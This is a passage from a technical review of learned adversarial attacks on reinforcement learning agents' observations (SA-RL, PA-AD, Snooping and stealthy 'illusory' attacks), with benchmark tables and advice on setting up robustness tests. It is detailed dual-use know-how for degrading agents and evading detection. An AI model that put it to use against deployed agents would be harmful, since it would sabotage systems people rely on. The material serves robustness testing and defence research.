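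Without an adversary, the victim walks to the target and earns +1. The adversary obtained from Lemma 1 makes it enter a trap repeatedly and never reach the target. The paper gives the reward as minus infinity, which must refer to the undiscounted total, because with the example's discount factor of 0.9, even losing 1 at every step would total only −10.

The table is correct for every cell, but the victim still fails because it treats every report as true. Zhang and colleagues call this an intrinsic weakness of the policy, rather than of the function approximator. In the same grid, a policy with a memory of eight internal states got close to the full reward against the same fixed adversary. However, that adversary was optimal against the lookup table, and a new one trained against the policy with memory might do better.

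### Training the adversary

The exact algorithm has to visit every state, which is impossible for a walking robot. Even a coarse grid with ten values for each of the walker's 17 observed numbers would have 10¹⁷ cells. A tester also rarely has formulas for the transition probabilities. Agents that learn to walk face the same two obstacles, and they get around them by using a neural network and learning from experience. Zhang and colleagues trained the adversary in the same way, a method that Sun and colleagues later named SA-RL. Each pass through the training loop has six steps:

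1. The adversary's network reads the true state s and outputs a probability distribution over perturbations, from which the algorithm draws one, Δ.
2. The algorithm adds Δ to s and projects the sum onto B(s). For a box, this means clipping each coordinate. With the walker's budget of 0.05, a proposed change of 0.08 becomes 0.05, and one of −0.02 stays as it is.
3. The victim receives the result, ŝ, and chooses an action.
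4. The simulator carries out that action from the true state s and returns a reward r and the next state s′.
5. The algorithm stores s, Δ, −r and s′. If the walker earned 4, the adversary's reward is −4.
6. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the adversary's network, so that perturbations followed by unexpectedly low victim rewards become more likely.

The network outputs a change to the state rather than a complete observation because B(s) is a tiny region around s. A network that output complete observations would first have to learn to copy the state to within a twentieth of a standard deviation. Projection also makes the penalty C unnecessary, since it prevents forbidden observations from reaching the victim.

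The adversary has a second network that estimates the value of each state to the adversary, as is standard in PPO. This network learns from episodes in which the attack is running, so its estimates, unlike those of the Robust Sarsa critic, include the damage that later perturbations will do.

The loop only needs to run the victim and record what happens, without using the victim's gradients, so it also works on a victim whose network is hidden or has no useful gradients. But it needs many episodes with the victim, and the tester must be able to read the true state and replace the observation throughout. In the code that Zhang, Chen and colleagues released, the attack is a mode of a program that trains victim and adversary in turn, with the victim's learning rate set to zero.

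### Results on undefended agents

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on PPO agents trained without any defense, in four MuJoCo tasks with the budgets given earlier. The agents always took the mean of their action distribution instead of sampling from it. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. For Robust Sarsa and SA-RL, it shows the strongest attack found in a search over training settings.

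| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

SA-RL produced the lowest return on every task. On Hopper and Walker2d, the return was about a fifth lower than under Robust Sarsa. The Walker2d result should not be compared with the 2020 table, because the PPO walker there had a higher clean return.

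On HalfCheetah and Ant, SA-RL lowered the return by over 1,100 points more than Robust Sarsa did. The victims failed to run under Robust Sarsa, collecting a positive return less than a tenth of the clean one, but ran backwards under SA-RL. These tasks reward forward speed, so a victim that lies still earns or loses little. To push the return far below zero, the adversary has to keep the victim moving in the wrong direction for much of the episode.

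Robust Sarsa did not find this behavior, probably because its critic learns from episodes in which the victim runs forward undisturbed, and these contain few examples of backward movement. SA-RL collects its data while attacking the victim. Once a perturbation slows or turns the victim, the next batch includes the states that follow, and the adversary can learn what to do in them.

On Walker2d, an adversary gains less from making the victim walk backwards, because the victim keeps collecting the bonus for staying upright.

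SA-RL can also be consistent. Hopper's returns had a standard deviation of 521 without an attack but only 9 under SA-RL, so the agent earned almost the same return in every attacked episode.

### Why "optimal" stands in quotation marks

Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when naming their attack, because Lemma 1 guarantees only that the objective is right. The optimal adversary is the best of all permitted functions from states to observations, but a network with two layers of 64 units can represent only some of them. PPO estimates the direction of improvement from a limited number of episodes and may settle on a local optimum. The result can also be sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate.

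Another attack with the same budget could lower an agent's return more than an optimal adversary only by chance. Robust Sarsa sometimes lowered it more than SA-RL did. Against an undefended PPO walker with a recurrent network, the return was 1,523 under SA-RL and 1,259 under Robust Sarsa. Returns varied so much between episodes that chance could explain this gap. But Robust Sarsa also produced the lower return against four of the defended agents in the same paper, so at least some of the learned adversaries were probably not optimal.

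A return under SA-RL is therefore still an attack return. Unlike the objectives of MAD and Robust Sarsa, however, SA-RL's objective has the strongest adversary as its optimum, so a tester can hope to narrow the gap by training more adversaries or training them better.

### Observations made of pixels

SA-RL becomes much harder to train when the observation is an image, because the adversary's action has as many coordinates as the observation. The action has 17 coordinates for the walker and 111 for Ant, but 7,056 for a single 84 × 84 pixel screen, a common size for Atari agents.

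The adversary begins by trying random perturbations, and in an image the effects of the individual pixel changes largely cancel. Suppose every pixel has the same small influence on some output of the victim's network. If all 7,056 pixels change in the direction that helps the adversary, the total effect is 7,056 times that of one pixel. If each changes in a random direction, the typical total is only √7,056 = 84 times the effect of one pixel, or about 1 percent of the maximum. For an observation with 17 coordinates, the typical total is still about a quarter of the maximum. A random perturbation of an image therefore rarely changes what the victim does, and when it does, the adversary can't tell from the reward which of the thousands of pixels were responsible.

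Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL adversaries against ordinary DQN agents on Atari games, with perturbation budgets of at most a quarter of one brightness level. The table compares these adversaries with random noise and with Huang and colleagues' one-step gradient attack, which makes the agent's preferred action less likely.

| Game | No attack | Random noise | Attack on the preferred action | SA-RL |
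|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 |
| Boxing | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 8,152 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 |

SA-RL did little more damage than random noise, even though its objective is correct. It lowered the return of agents trained with another algorithm, advantage actor-critic, by at most 1 percent on each of six games. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL for the same number of steps as their own attack, so longer training might have produced stronger adversaries. But a tester who trained SA-RL for an ordinary number of steps could attack a fragile Atari agent and measure nearly the same return as without an attack.

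Russo and Proutiere avoided the problem by training the adversary on a few features extracted from each image. Sun and colleagues object that choosing these features takes expert knowledge that testers often lack. A gradient attack doesn't need them, since backpropagation through the victim's network gives the useful direction for every pixel at once. On its own, however, a gradient attack optimizes only for the current step.

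## PA-AD: a learned director and a gradient-based actor

Sun and colleagues combined learning and gradients in an attack they call policy adversarial actor director (PA-AD). Its director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, decides at each step how the victim's behavior should change. Its actor, a gradient search, looks for the perturbation that produces this change. The director can therefore plan over whole episodes without having to output an image. The actor in PA-AD is not trained, unlike the policy called the "actor" in actor-critic algorithms.

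### Perturbing the policy instead of the observation

When an adversary ν shows the victim ν(s) in state s, the victim draws its action from π(· | ν(s)). Someone who saw only the true states and the actions would think that the victim was following a different policy, namely

π_ν(· | s) = π(· | ν(s)).

The environment responds only to the actions, so two adversaries that produce the same π_ν give the victim the same expected return, even if their perturbations differ. An attacker can therefore search over policies instead of observations.

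The space of policies is usually much smaller than the space of observations. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the victim's policy in a given state consists of at most 18 probabilities, while a single screen has 7,056 pixels. In Ant, the victim observes 111 numbers and outputs 8 torques. The effect of a change in the policy is also simpler to learn because it depends only on the environment, whereas the effect of a change in the observation depends on the victim's network as well.

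The perturbation budget limits which policies an attacker can induce. Sun and colleagues define the admissible adversarial policy set as all policies π_ν induced by an adversary ν that stays within the budget in every state. In the earlier two-state example, where the victim picks a₁ with probability 0.8, the set contains every policy that picks a₁ with probability between 0.6 and 1 in s₁ and between 0.5 and 1 in s₂.

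For a neural network, the set is harder to write down, because its shape depends on how the network reacts to every observation in the box. Sun and colleagues prove that the set is connected and compact if the network is continuous. Compactness means that there is a farthest point the attacker can reach in any direction it can push the victim's probabilities.

### The outermost boundary

Sun and colleagues call these farthest points the outermost boundary. A policy in the set lies on this boundary if, in every state, the attacker cannot push the action probabilities any further from the victim's own in the same direction. In the example, each state has two directions, toward a₁ and away from it, so the boundary consists of four policies.

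| Probability of a₁ in s₁ | Probability of a₁ in s₂ | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |

Theorem 4 of the paper states that the outermost boundary always contains a policy induced by an optimal adversary. Here it is the third policy, where the adversary lures the victim into s₂ and then attacks. An attacker can therefore ignore the policies inside the boundary and choose only a direction in each state.

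The proof rests on a fact that Sun and colleagues take from earlier work by Dadashi and colleagues. Fix the victim's behavior in every state except s. In s, let the action probabilities move along a straight line from the victim's own (α = 0) to the farthest reachable point in some direction (α = 1). The value of s then satisfies V(s) = A(α) + B(α)·V(s), or

V(s) = A(α) / (1 − B(α)),

where A is the expected discounted reward before the victim next returns to s, and B is the expected discount factor at that return. Both are linear in α, because α only mixes the probabilities of the action taken in s. A ratio of two linear functions with a positive denominator either rises all the way, falls all the way or stays constant. The values of the other states move in the same direction as V(s) or not at all, since they depend on it only through the chance of reaching s.

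Suppose an optimal adversary pushes the probabilities in s only part of the way. Because the adversary is optimal, this partial push cannot leave the victim better off than no push. The value therefore falls or stays constant along the line, so pushing all the way does at least as much harm. Repeating the argument for the other states moves the adversary onto the boundary without weakening it.

The worst observation, by contrast, can lie anywhere in B(s), because a small change in the input may alter a network's output more than a large one. MAD also pushes the policy as far as it can, but it picks the direction in which the policy moves farthest, regardless of what happens afterwards, while PA-AD learns the direction from the returns.

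### One step of the attack

The algorithm trains the director by running the victim, as SA-RL does with its adversary. At each time step:

1. The director reads the true state s and outputs an instruction d, which is either a direction for the victim's action probabilities or a target action.
2. The actor searches B(s) for the observation ŝ that best carries out the instruction.
3. The victim receives ŝ and chooses an action.
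4. The environment carries out that action from the true state and returns a reward r and the next state s′.
5. The algorithm stores s, d, −r and s′, and uses this data to update the director with any standard reinforcement learning method.

In PA-AD, the director's environment includes the actor as well as the victim, which was already part of the adversary's environment in SA-RL. The director's transitions and rewards follow the SA-RL formulas with ŝ replaced by g(s, d), the observation that the actor finds. The director still sees the full state, but it has far fewer choices than the SA-RL adversary.

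### What the actor optimizes

The actor's objective depends on how the victim acts. Some victims, such as a DQN, always take the action with the highest score. For them, the instruction is a target action, and the actor maximizes its lead over the strongest competitor:

max over ŝ in B(s) of [π(d | ŝ) − max over a ≠ d of π(a | ŝ)].

For a DQN, Sun and colleagues obtain these probabilities by applying a softmax to the value estimates, as Huang and colleagues did. If the best permitted observation gives the target action a probability of 0.45 and the next most likely action 0.40, the victim takes the target action. If the best permitted observation gives the target action only 0.30 and another action 0.50, no permitted observation can trigger the target action, and the victim takes a different one. The director's reward depends on the action the victim takes, so the director can learn which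 instructions work in which states.

When the victim samples its action, the director gives a finer instruction d, a list with one number per action. The numbers sum to zero because any probability taken from one action must go to another. The actor maximizes the size of the shift in the victim's action probabilities, ‖π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s)‖, subject to the shift pointing exactly in the direction d.

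The earlier decision among three actions with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 shows why the direction matters. The instruction (0, −1, 1) moves probability from the second action to the third and lowers the expected return to 5.5, while (−1, 0, 1) moves it from the first action to the third and lowers the return to 4.5. A director that tries both will find that taking probability from the first action reduces the return more.

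The exact constraint is hard to satisfy with a neural network, so in practice the actor maximizes a relaxed objective:

‖π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s)‖ + λ · cos(π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s), d).

The cosine is 1 if the shift points exactly in the requested direction and 0 if it is perpendicular. The weight λ sets how much the cosine counts relative to the shift's size. With λ = 1, the default, a shift of 0.1 in exactly the requested direction scores 1.1, while a shift of 0.3 with a cosine of 0.7 scores 1.0. With λ = 0.2, the larger shift scores higher, at 0.44 against 0.30.

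Sun and colleagues varied λ from 0.2 to 5 and found little effect. Returns stayed between −18 and −20 on Pong and between −2,239 and −2,597 on Ant. This test is weak evidence about the relaxation, because the clean returns listed with it match those of deterministic victims, and the objectives given for such victims contain no λ.

For continuous actions, the director outputs a target action d, such as six torques for the walker, and the actor minimizes the distance ‖π(ŝ) − d‖ between the victim's action and the target. If the victim samples its action from a normal distribution, the actor can steer the distribution's mean. Another version minimizes the KL divergence from the victim's distribution to a narrow normal distribution around the target.

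Theorem 4 does not justify pushing torques as far as possible, because it depends on the return being a ratio of linear functions of the action probabilities, and the return has no such simple relation to the size of a torque. For example, a moderate push at the hip might make the walker stumble when a stronger one would restore its balance. The continuous version does not need the theorem, because the director can set any torques as the target, including moderate ones.

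### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director and an actor that solves its problem exactly together form an optimal adversary (Theorem 7). The result holds for any victim and budget in environments with finitely many states and actions.

For a victim that samples its actions, the proof starts from an optimal adversary on the outermost boundary, which exists by Theorem 4. In each state, the director can output the direction from the victim's action probabilities to those this adversary induces. Only one boundary point lies in that direction, so the actor must produce the same probabilities. The director can therefore reproduce an optimal adversary, and an optimal director does at least as well. For a deterministic victim, the proof is shorter because the actor's best observation triggers the target action whenever any permitted observation does.

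The theorem, like Lemma 1 for SA-RL, guarantees that the attack has the right objective, but not that training reaches the optimum. On undefended Atari agents, the actor takes a single FGSM step, which may miss the best observation. For victims that sample their actions, it also uses the relaxed objective. Sun and colleagues argue that these errors matter less than the difficulty of exploring a large problem, which PA-AD reduces, but only experiments can show whether this is true.

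### Access to the victim

PA-AD needs access to the victim's network because the actor computes gradients through it, while SA-RL does not. This rarely matters to developers testing their own agents. Someone without access could train a substitute agent on the same task, run PA-AD against it and use the resulting perturbations against the real victim. Sun and colleagues suggest this approach but leave it to future work, and their optimality theorem would not cover it.

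The PA-AD paper recommends SA-RL when the attacker cannot see the agent's network, when there are far more actions than numbers in each observation, or when the state space is small and discrete. PA-AD suits a known network with large observations and few actions. Its tests on images have used Atari games, which have few actions. According to *SEBA* (2025), which presents an attack on hidden networks, earlier work had not attacked agents that choose continuous actions from images.

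### Results on Atari

Sun and colleagues attacked undefended DQN agents on seven Atari games. They trained the PA-AD director and the SA-RL adversary for 5 million frames each, nearly as many as the 6 million used to train the victims. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes. The one-step column shows the lowest return from four attacks: two versions of the attack on the preferred action, one that uses the victim's action values, and MAD.

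| Game | Budget ε | No attack | Strongest one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |

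PA-AD produced the lowest return on every game, although its lead on Seaquest is small enough to be due to chance. In Pong, where a game ends when one side has 21 points, the agent went from winning every point to losing every point. The perturbation budget was about a twentieth of one brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image to store, so the attacker needs access to the numbers that enter the network. The attack also shows that the agent's choices depended little on anything a viewer could see.

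Comparing PA-AD with Huang and colleagues' attack isolates the effect of the director, because both attacks took a single FGSM step through the same network with the same budget. Huang and colleagues' attack left returns of −10 on Pong and 17,012 on RoadRunner, compared with −21 and 0 for PA-AD. PA-AD did more damage because its director chose which action to cause instead of only preventing the preferred one.

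PA-AD also produced the lowest return on all six games played by advantage actor-critic agents, which sample their actions. On RoadRunner, it reduced the return from 34,367 to 2,773, while the strongest one-step attack reduced it to 5,410.

### Results on MuJoCo

PA-AD's advantage is much smaller on MuJoCo, where the observations are also much smaller. Sun and colleagues attacked the same undefended PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues had used to test SA-RL. For each task, they trained 50 PA-AD adversaries with different settings and reported the strongest.

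| Task | Observed numbers | Torques | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 3,167 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 8 | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |

The gap is largest on Ant, which has by far the most observed numbers for each torque. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL was stronger by about 300 points, which is too much to be chance over 50 episodes. SA-RL had the same budget, so the best of the 50 PA-AD adversaries was not optimal there.

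A later test was less favorable to PA-AD. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) attacked two undefended agents on each of the same four tasks, one trained with PPO and the other with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns action values and reuses old experience. They also trained the adversaries with both algorithms. SA-RL produced the lowest return for six of the eight agents and PA-AD for two. On Ant, PA-AD was stronger against the PPO agent (a return of −404, compared with 511 for the best SA-RL adversary), but SA-RL was stronger against the SAC agent (−1,953, compared with −1,047). Each figure averages only 20 episodes, and some of the differences between the two attacks could easily be due to chance.

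The algorithm that trained the adversary sometimes mattered more than the type of attack. SA-RL left the PPO walker with a return of 540 when trained with SAC and 1,961 when trained with PPO, and PA-AD left it with 624 and 2,098, respectively. On Hopper, by contrast, adversaries trained with PPO were much stronger against the PPO agent than those trained with SAC. On tasks where the agent observes only a few numbers, a tester therefore has no good reason to run only one of the attacks, or to train it with only one algorithm.

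Wang and colleagues list a PA-AD baseline in which a single learned network outputs the perturbation directly, as in SA-RL, with no actor. Its returns do not belong in this comparison because they are weak evidence about the attack described here.

### Speed and sensitivity to settings

In Sun and colleagues' training curves for Ant, averaged over 10 runs, PA-AD already lowered the victim's return substantially at the start of training, and it converged faster than SA-RL. An untrained director gives random instructions, but the actor still uses the budget to move the victim's actions toward them. PA-AD therefore starts out roughly as strong as MAD, whereas an untrained SA-RL adversary adds little more than random noise.

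For the walker, they trained both attacks with 216 combinations of settings, varying two learning rates, the amount of random exploration and PPO's limit on each update. Only one SA-RL adversary reduced the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the clean return of 4,472. About 10 percent of the PA-AD adversaries reduced it to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10 percent to between 1,000 and 2,000.

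A tester who tried ten of these combinations at random would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the stronger PA-AD adversaries. The chance of including the one good SA-RL combination would be about 5 percent, and a tester who missed it would probably conclude that an undefended walker was robust.

On Sun and colleagues' graphics processors, training a PA-AD adversary took 20 to 24 percent less time than training an SA-RL adversary for the same number of steps. Training took 1.46 hours instead of 1.92 on Walker2d, and 3.76 instead of 4.88 on Ant. PA-AD saves time because its network has fewer outputs, but it also has to compute a gradient through the victim at every step. Using more gradient steps per perturbation would make it slower.

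Andam and colleagues found the opposite on ordinary processors. For each agent they tested, 1,296 PA-AD adversaries took about 935 CPU-hours, or roughly 43 minutes each, while 600 SA-RL adversaries took about 275 CPU-hours, or roughly 28 minutes each. Their tasks had at most 17 observed numbers, so a smaller output saved little. The extra time did not make PA-AD a consistently stronger attack. It was the strongest of three attacks in only 3 of 24 cases, and all 24 involved agents trained to be robust.

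### Small environments with a known worst case

The true worst-case return on a large task is unknown, so comparing two attacks can show which is stronger but not how close either is to optimal. Sun and colleagues therefore also ran PA-AD in three small environments.

One environment has two states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.8. The attacker may change the victim's action probabilities in the first state by a distance of up to 0.2, without a network in between. Every attack tested ended on the boundary of the allowed region, as Theorem 4 suggests, but only PA-AD found the point with the lowest value. The margin was small. With the listed rewards and transitions, the victim's value in the first state is 1.56 without an attack and 1.38 in the worst case, and making the action with the highest value less likely already lowers it to 1.40. This environment tests PA-AD's objective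 but not its gradient search.

The second is CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart using four observed numbers and two actions. The victim sampled its actions, so the actor had to use the relaxed objective. PA-AD and SA-RL converged to the same return, and PA-AD converged faster. Sun and colleagues conclude that both found the optimal adversary. That is plausible for such a small problem, but the two attacks could also have reached the same return because they share a weakness.

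MountainCar gives the clearest result because its lowest possible return is known. The agent loses one point per step until its underpowered car reaches the top of a hill, and the episode ends after at most 200 steps, so no adversary can push the return below −200. PA-AD lowered a DQN agent's return to −199.45, which means the car almost never reached the top in time. With the same number of training steps, SA-RL lowered the return only to −128.

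Sun and colleagues attribute SA-RL's failure in MountainCar to the rewards. The size of the observation cannot explain it, because the observation consists of only two numbers, the car's position and speed. The victim loses one point at every step whatever it does, and the adversary gains only if it delays the car's arrival. Random perturbations seldom do that, so SA-RL has little to learn from. A PA-AD director chooses among three target actions, and even a random choice often changes what the car does.

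## How a test with learned adversaries is set up

SA-RL and PA-AD both target the worst-case return, but a tester using either one must still decide what the adversary may see and change, how many adversaries to train against each agent, and which of the resulting returns to publish. Testers who choose differently can attack the same agent with the same algorithm and reach opposite conclusions.

### What the adversary knows

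White-box attacks, such as PA-AD, need access to the victim's network, while black-box attacks, such as SA-RL, only need to run the victim.

A black-box attacker can also get gradients from an imitation of the victim. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested such an attack, called Snooping. They recorded the victim's observations and actions for 100 episodes, trained a second network to copy its behavior, ran MAD on the copy and showed the resulting observations to the real victim. Against SA-PPO, this did about as much damage as MAD with full access. On Hopper, the return was 2,509 under Snooping and 2,652 under MAD. On Walker2d, it was 3,928 under Snooping and 3,668 under MAD. Against an undefended Ant, MAD with full access did much more damage, with a return of 1,759 compared with 3,668 under Snooping.

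Keeping the network secret is therefore an unreliable defense, and developers should give the adversary full access when they test their own agent.

The adversary should also account for any filter that processes the observation before it reaches the network. In *RoAd-RL*, the attack receives the observation, the policy and the test settings, and a separate defense then processes the perturbed observation. One defense averages the last three observations. On a simulated moon landing, it raised a SAC agent's score under PGD from 0.59 to 0.75, where 1 is clean performance. But the attack computed its perturbations without accounting for the averaging, so the improvement may disappear against an attack that does.

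*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of attacker on four agents from the Dreamer family, which act from camera images and keep an internal model of the world. Filtering the images by compression, smoothing or added noise recovered little of the lost performance once the attacker accounted for the filtering.

Averaging also gives the victim a memory. A perturbation of 0.05 moves a three-step average by only 0.017 if it is applied at a single step, but by 0.05 if it is applied at three steps in a row. Perturbations that alternate between 0.05 and −0.05 largely cancel. The best perturbation now depends on the adversary's earlier ones, so the adversary needs a recurrent network, as in the 2021 tests on recurrent victims.

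### How much the adversary may change

The same perturbation budget allows different changes depending on how the tester measures distance. With HalfCheetah's box of ε = 0.15, the adversary can change all 17 observed numbers by up to 0.15 at once, which is a straight-line distance of up to 0.15 × √17 = 0.62. If 0.15 instead limits the straight-line distance, an adversary that changes all 17 numbers equally can change each by only 0.036. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses the straight-line distance on HalfCheetah, and RoAd-RL uses it for agents with continuous actions, so their budgets are not comparable with those of the MuJoCo tests in the earlier sections, even where the numbers match.

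A per-step budget lets the adversary perturb all 1,000 steps of an episode at full strength. A whole-episode budget forces it to choose which steps to perturb and to track its remaining budget. ARB4WM compares attacks on every frame, on half of the sequence and on occasional frames. Across 20 simulated tasks, early or frequent perturbations were especially harmful, so a test that allows only late or rare ones is likely to make an agent look more robust.

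How much the adversary can change its perturbation from one step to the next also matters. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) write in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* that most earlier methods studied noise that is independent across time, whereas real errors at nearby times are usually related. For example, a GPS receiver that reads two meters too far east will probably still be off in the same way a tenth of a second later.

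A tester can model this by limiting how much the perturbation changes between steps. If the walker's budget is 0.05 and the perturbation of each coordinate may change by at most 0.01 per step, the adversary needs ten steps to move a coordinate's perturbation from one edge of the box to the other. The perturbations allowed at each step depend on the previous one, so the adversary needs the previous perturbation as an input along with the true state.

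### Attacks that are hard to detect

A sequence of observations can stay within the budget at every step and still look wrong. If a walker's reported knee angle jumps back and forth while its reported knee speed stays near zero, a simple program could detect the contradiction. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) argues that existing attacks on observations share this weakness, and that attackers want to avoid detection because it can trigger a security response.

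Some attacks are learned under a limit on statistical detectability, meaning how well any test could tell attacked episodes from ordinary ones. This limit is also written ε, although it does not measure the size of a perturbation. The algorithm that learns these attacks uses dual ascent, which raises the weight on a constraint while the attack violates it and lowers the weight when the attack is within the limit. The resulting attacks were significantly harder for automated methods to detect than existing ones, and a small study suggested the same holds for people.

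Wang and colleagues include a simpler version in their comparison of attacks on camera-based agents. For an image o, a perturbation δ and a prediction ô of what the clean image should look like, the attack is meant to minimize

Q(o, π(o + δ)) + λ · D(o + δ, ô),

where D is a distance between images. The first term makes the victim choose a bad action, and the second keeps the image plausible. Suppose one perturbation lowers the action value by 30 at a distance of 2, and another lowers it by 20 at a distance of 0.5. The attack prefers the first if λ is below 6.7 and the second if λ is higher. Unlike a limit on detectability, a fixed λ does not guarantee that the attack stays hidden.

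The formula in their appendix has a minus sign before the action value, and the algorithm below it takes steps that lower the whole expression. Implementing both as written would steer the victim toward better actions. The code may well be correct, but a tester who reimplements a published attack should first check that it harms an undefended agent.

### The objection that the worst case is too harsh

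Most sensor errors do not come from an opponent who knows the agent's weaknesses. An adversary that can choose the worst error at every step may also make a task impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) gives the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from large errors elsewhere, but an attack that destroys all useful information on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, even with unlimited training. A robust agent should learn to take another route if there is one, but otherwise it learns nothing from training against this attack.

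The paper therefore limits an attack by the return it leaves within reach. Take the value of an action in a state under optimal play without an attack, and its value under the strongest attack when the agent plays as well as possible against that attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent adapted to it can still reach at least

worst value + α · (clean value − worst value).

If the clean value is 100, the worst value is 20 and α is 0.6, an adapted agent must still be able to reach 68. This limit depends on the task and the attack, not on the agent under test, so a fixed victim that has not adapted may collect far less.

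Computing these values exactly would require solving the task again for every possible attack, so the practical version estimates them. A gradient attack picks the direction of the perturbation. A learned critic estimates the return that a slowly updated copy of the agent would get at each of 40 perturbation sizes, and the algorithm finds the largest size that leaves enough return. It then draws the actual size at random, so that 99 percent of draws fall below this limit. The paper uses an exponential distribution, for which the average draw is only about a fifth of the limit, so the attacks are considerably milder than the definition allows.

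The experiments used this method to train HalfCheetah agents. Agents trained with one fixed perturbation size did well at that size but poorly at others. Training with random sizes gave broader robustness, and training with α = 0.6 gave higher returns than both approaches at most sizes, including zero. These results support using milder attacks in training but do not show a high worst-case return, because the tests included no learned adversary. They used one random and two gradient-based attacks, all of which use only the current step.

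The objection is also weaker for testing than for training, because the victim's policy is fixed during a test and an attack that is too strong cannot disrupt its learning. The attack can only make the result hard to interpret, since a low return may mean either that the victim is fragile or that no agent could have done better under that attack.

A tester can check this by training a new agent against the fixed adversary. If the new agent earns a high return, the task was still solvable and the original policy was at fault. In the small grid from the 2021 paper, the policy with memory earned a high return.

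### What a restricted test can support

Restricting an adversary leaves it fewer options, so the worst-case return can only stay the same or rise. Suppose an ideal search finds that a walker's worst-case return is 3,000 when perturbations stay within 0.05 and change by at most 0.01 per step. The developer could then say that the walker tolerates slowly drifting sensors. The result would not cover an attacker who controls the sensor feed, because that attacker could change the perturbation by more than 0.01 per step.

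A failure found with a restricted adversary also applies to the broader test. If a drifting perturbation within the same box reduces the return to 1,000, the unrestricted worst case is 1,000 or lower, because an unrestricted adversary can drift too. If a restricted attack does more damage than an unrestricted one with the same per-step budget, beyond what chance can explain, the unrestricted search missed a stronger attack.

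Realistic restrictions on the adversary are reasonable as long as they are stated with the robustness claim. Someone worried about worn sensors, for example, may care more about drift than about an intruder with access to the network. But papers on defenses usually claim robustness to any perturbation within the box, and testing that claim requires an adversary that can use the whole box.

### Searching for a strong adversary

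Once the rules are set, the tester needs a strong adversary that follows them. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 SA-RL adversaries against each agent and reported the one that left the agent with the lowest return. The adversaries differed in the learning rates of their two networks, whether these rates declined during training, and how strongly the algorithm encouraged random exploration. For Robust Sarsa, they trained 30 critics per agent and again kept the strongest attack.

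Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they write that this search "guarantees the strength of this attack". In the test by Sun and colleagues described in the previous section, only one of 216 SA-RL adversaries did serious damage to an undefended walker. If one setting in 216 works, a tester who draws 100 settings at random has a 37 percent chance of finding one that works. The chance rises to 60 percent with 200 draws and 95 percent with about 650. Zhang and colleagues improved their odds by searching near learning rates that had worked in training, but good settings for one victim may be poor for another.

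Andam and colleagues drew the same lesson in September 2026. They trained 2,328 adversaries for each defense on each task because Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD are all sensitive to their settings. They report that earlier work used 30, 50 or 216.

| Attack | Settings | Random seeds | Adversaries | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 3 | 432 | 172 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 3 | 600 | 275 |
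| PA-AD | 432 | 3 | 1,296 | 935 |
| Total | 776 | 3 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

The paper describes each adversary as having its own configuration, but the search ranges in its appendix contain 776 combinations, which matches the total number of adversaries only if each combination was used with three seeds. Repeating the training with different seeds is useful because the same settings can produce a strong adversary with one seed and a weak one with another.

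Each SA-RL or PA-AD adversary trained for 2 million steps, as many as the victim. Together, the learned adversaries for a single agent used about 1,900 times as many steps as the agent's own training. The experiments with eight defenses on three tasks took 33,168 CPU-hours, or almost four years on one processor, excluding the preliminary attacks that helped choose which agents to test. The tasks and the two-layer networks were small by current standards.

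Training more adversaries does not help if they all miss the same weaknesses in the policy. Andam and colleagues trained every SA-RL and PA-AD adversary with PPO, although Nakanishi and colleagues had found that adversaries trained with SAC were sometimes far stronger. Trying a second training algorithm may be a better use of some of the compute than searching a finer grid of learning rates.

Software can also choose the attack settings. ARB4WM describes an earlier system, WMAttack, that searches over attack types, numbers of steps, restarts and timing within a fixed computing budget. WMAttack found stronger attacks on world-model agents than the hand-selected baselines.

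### Choosing which agent to attack

Two reinforcement learning agents trained with identical settings can differ greatly in robustness. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents for each defense and task and reported the one with median robustness. The median is closer than the best result to what a typical developer should expect.

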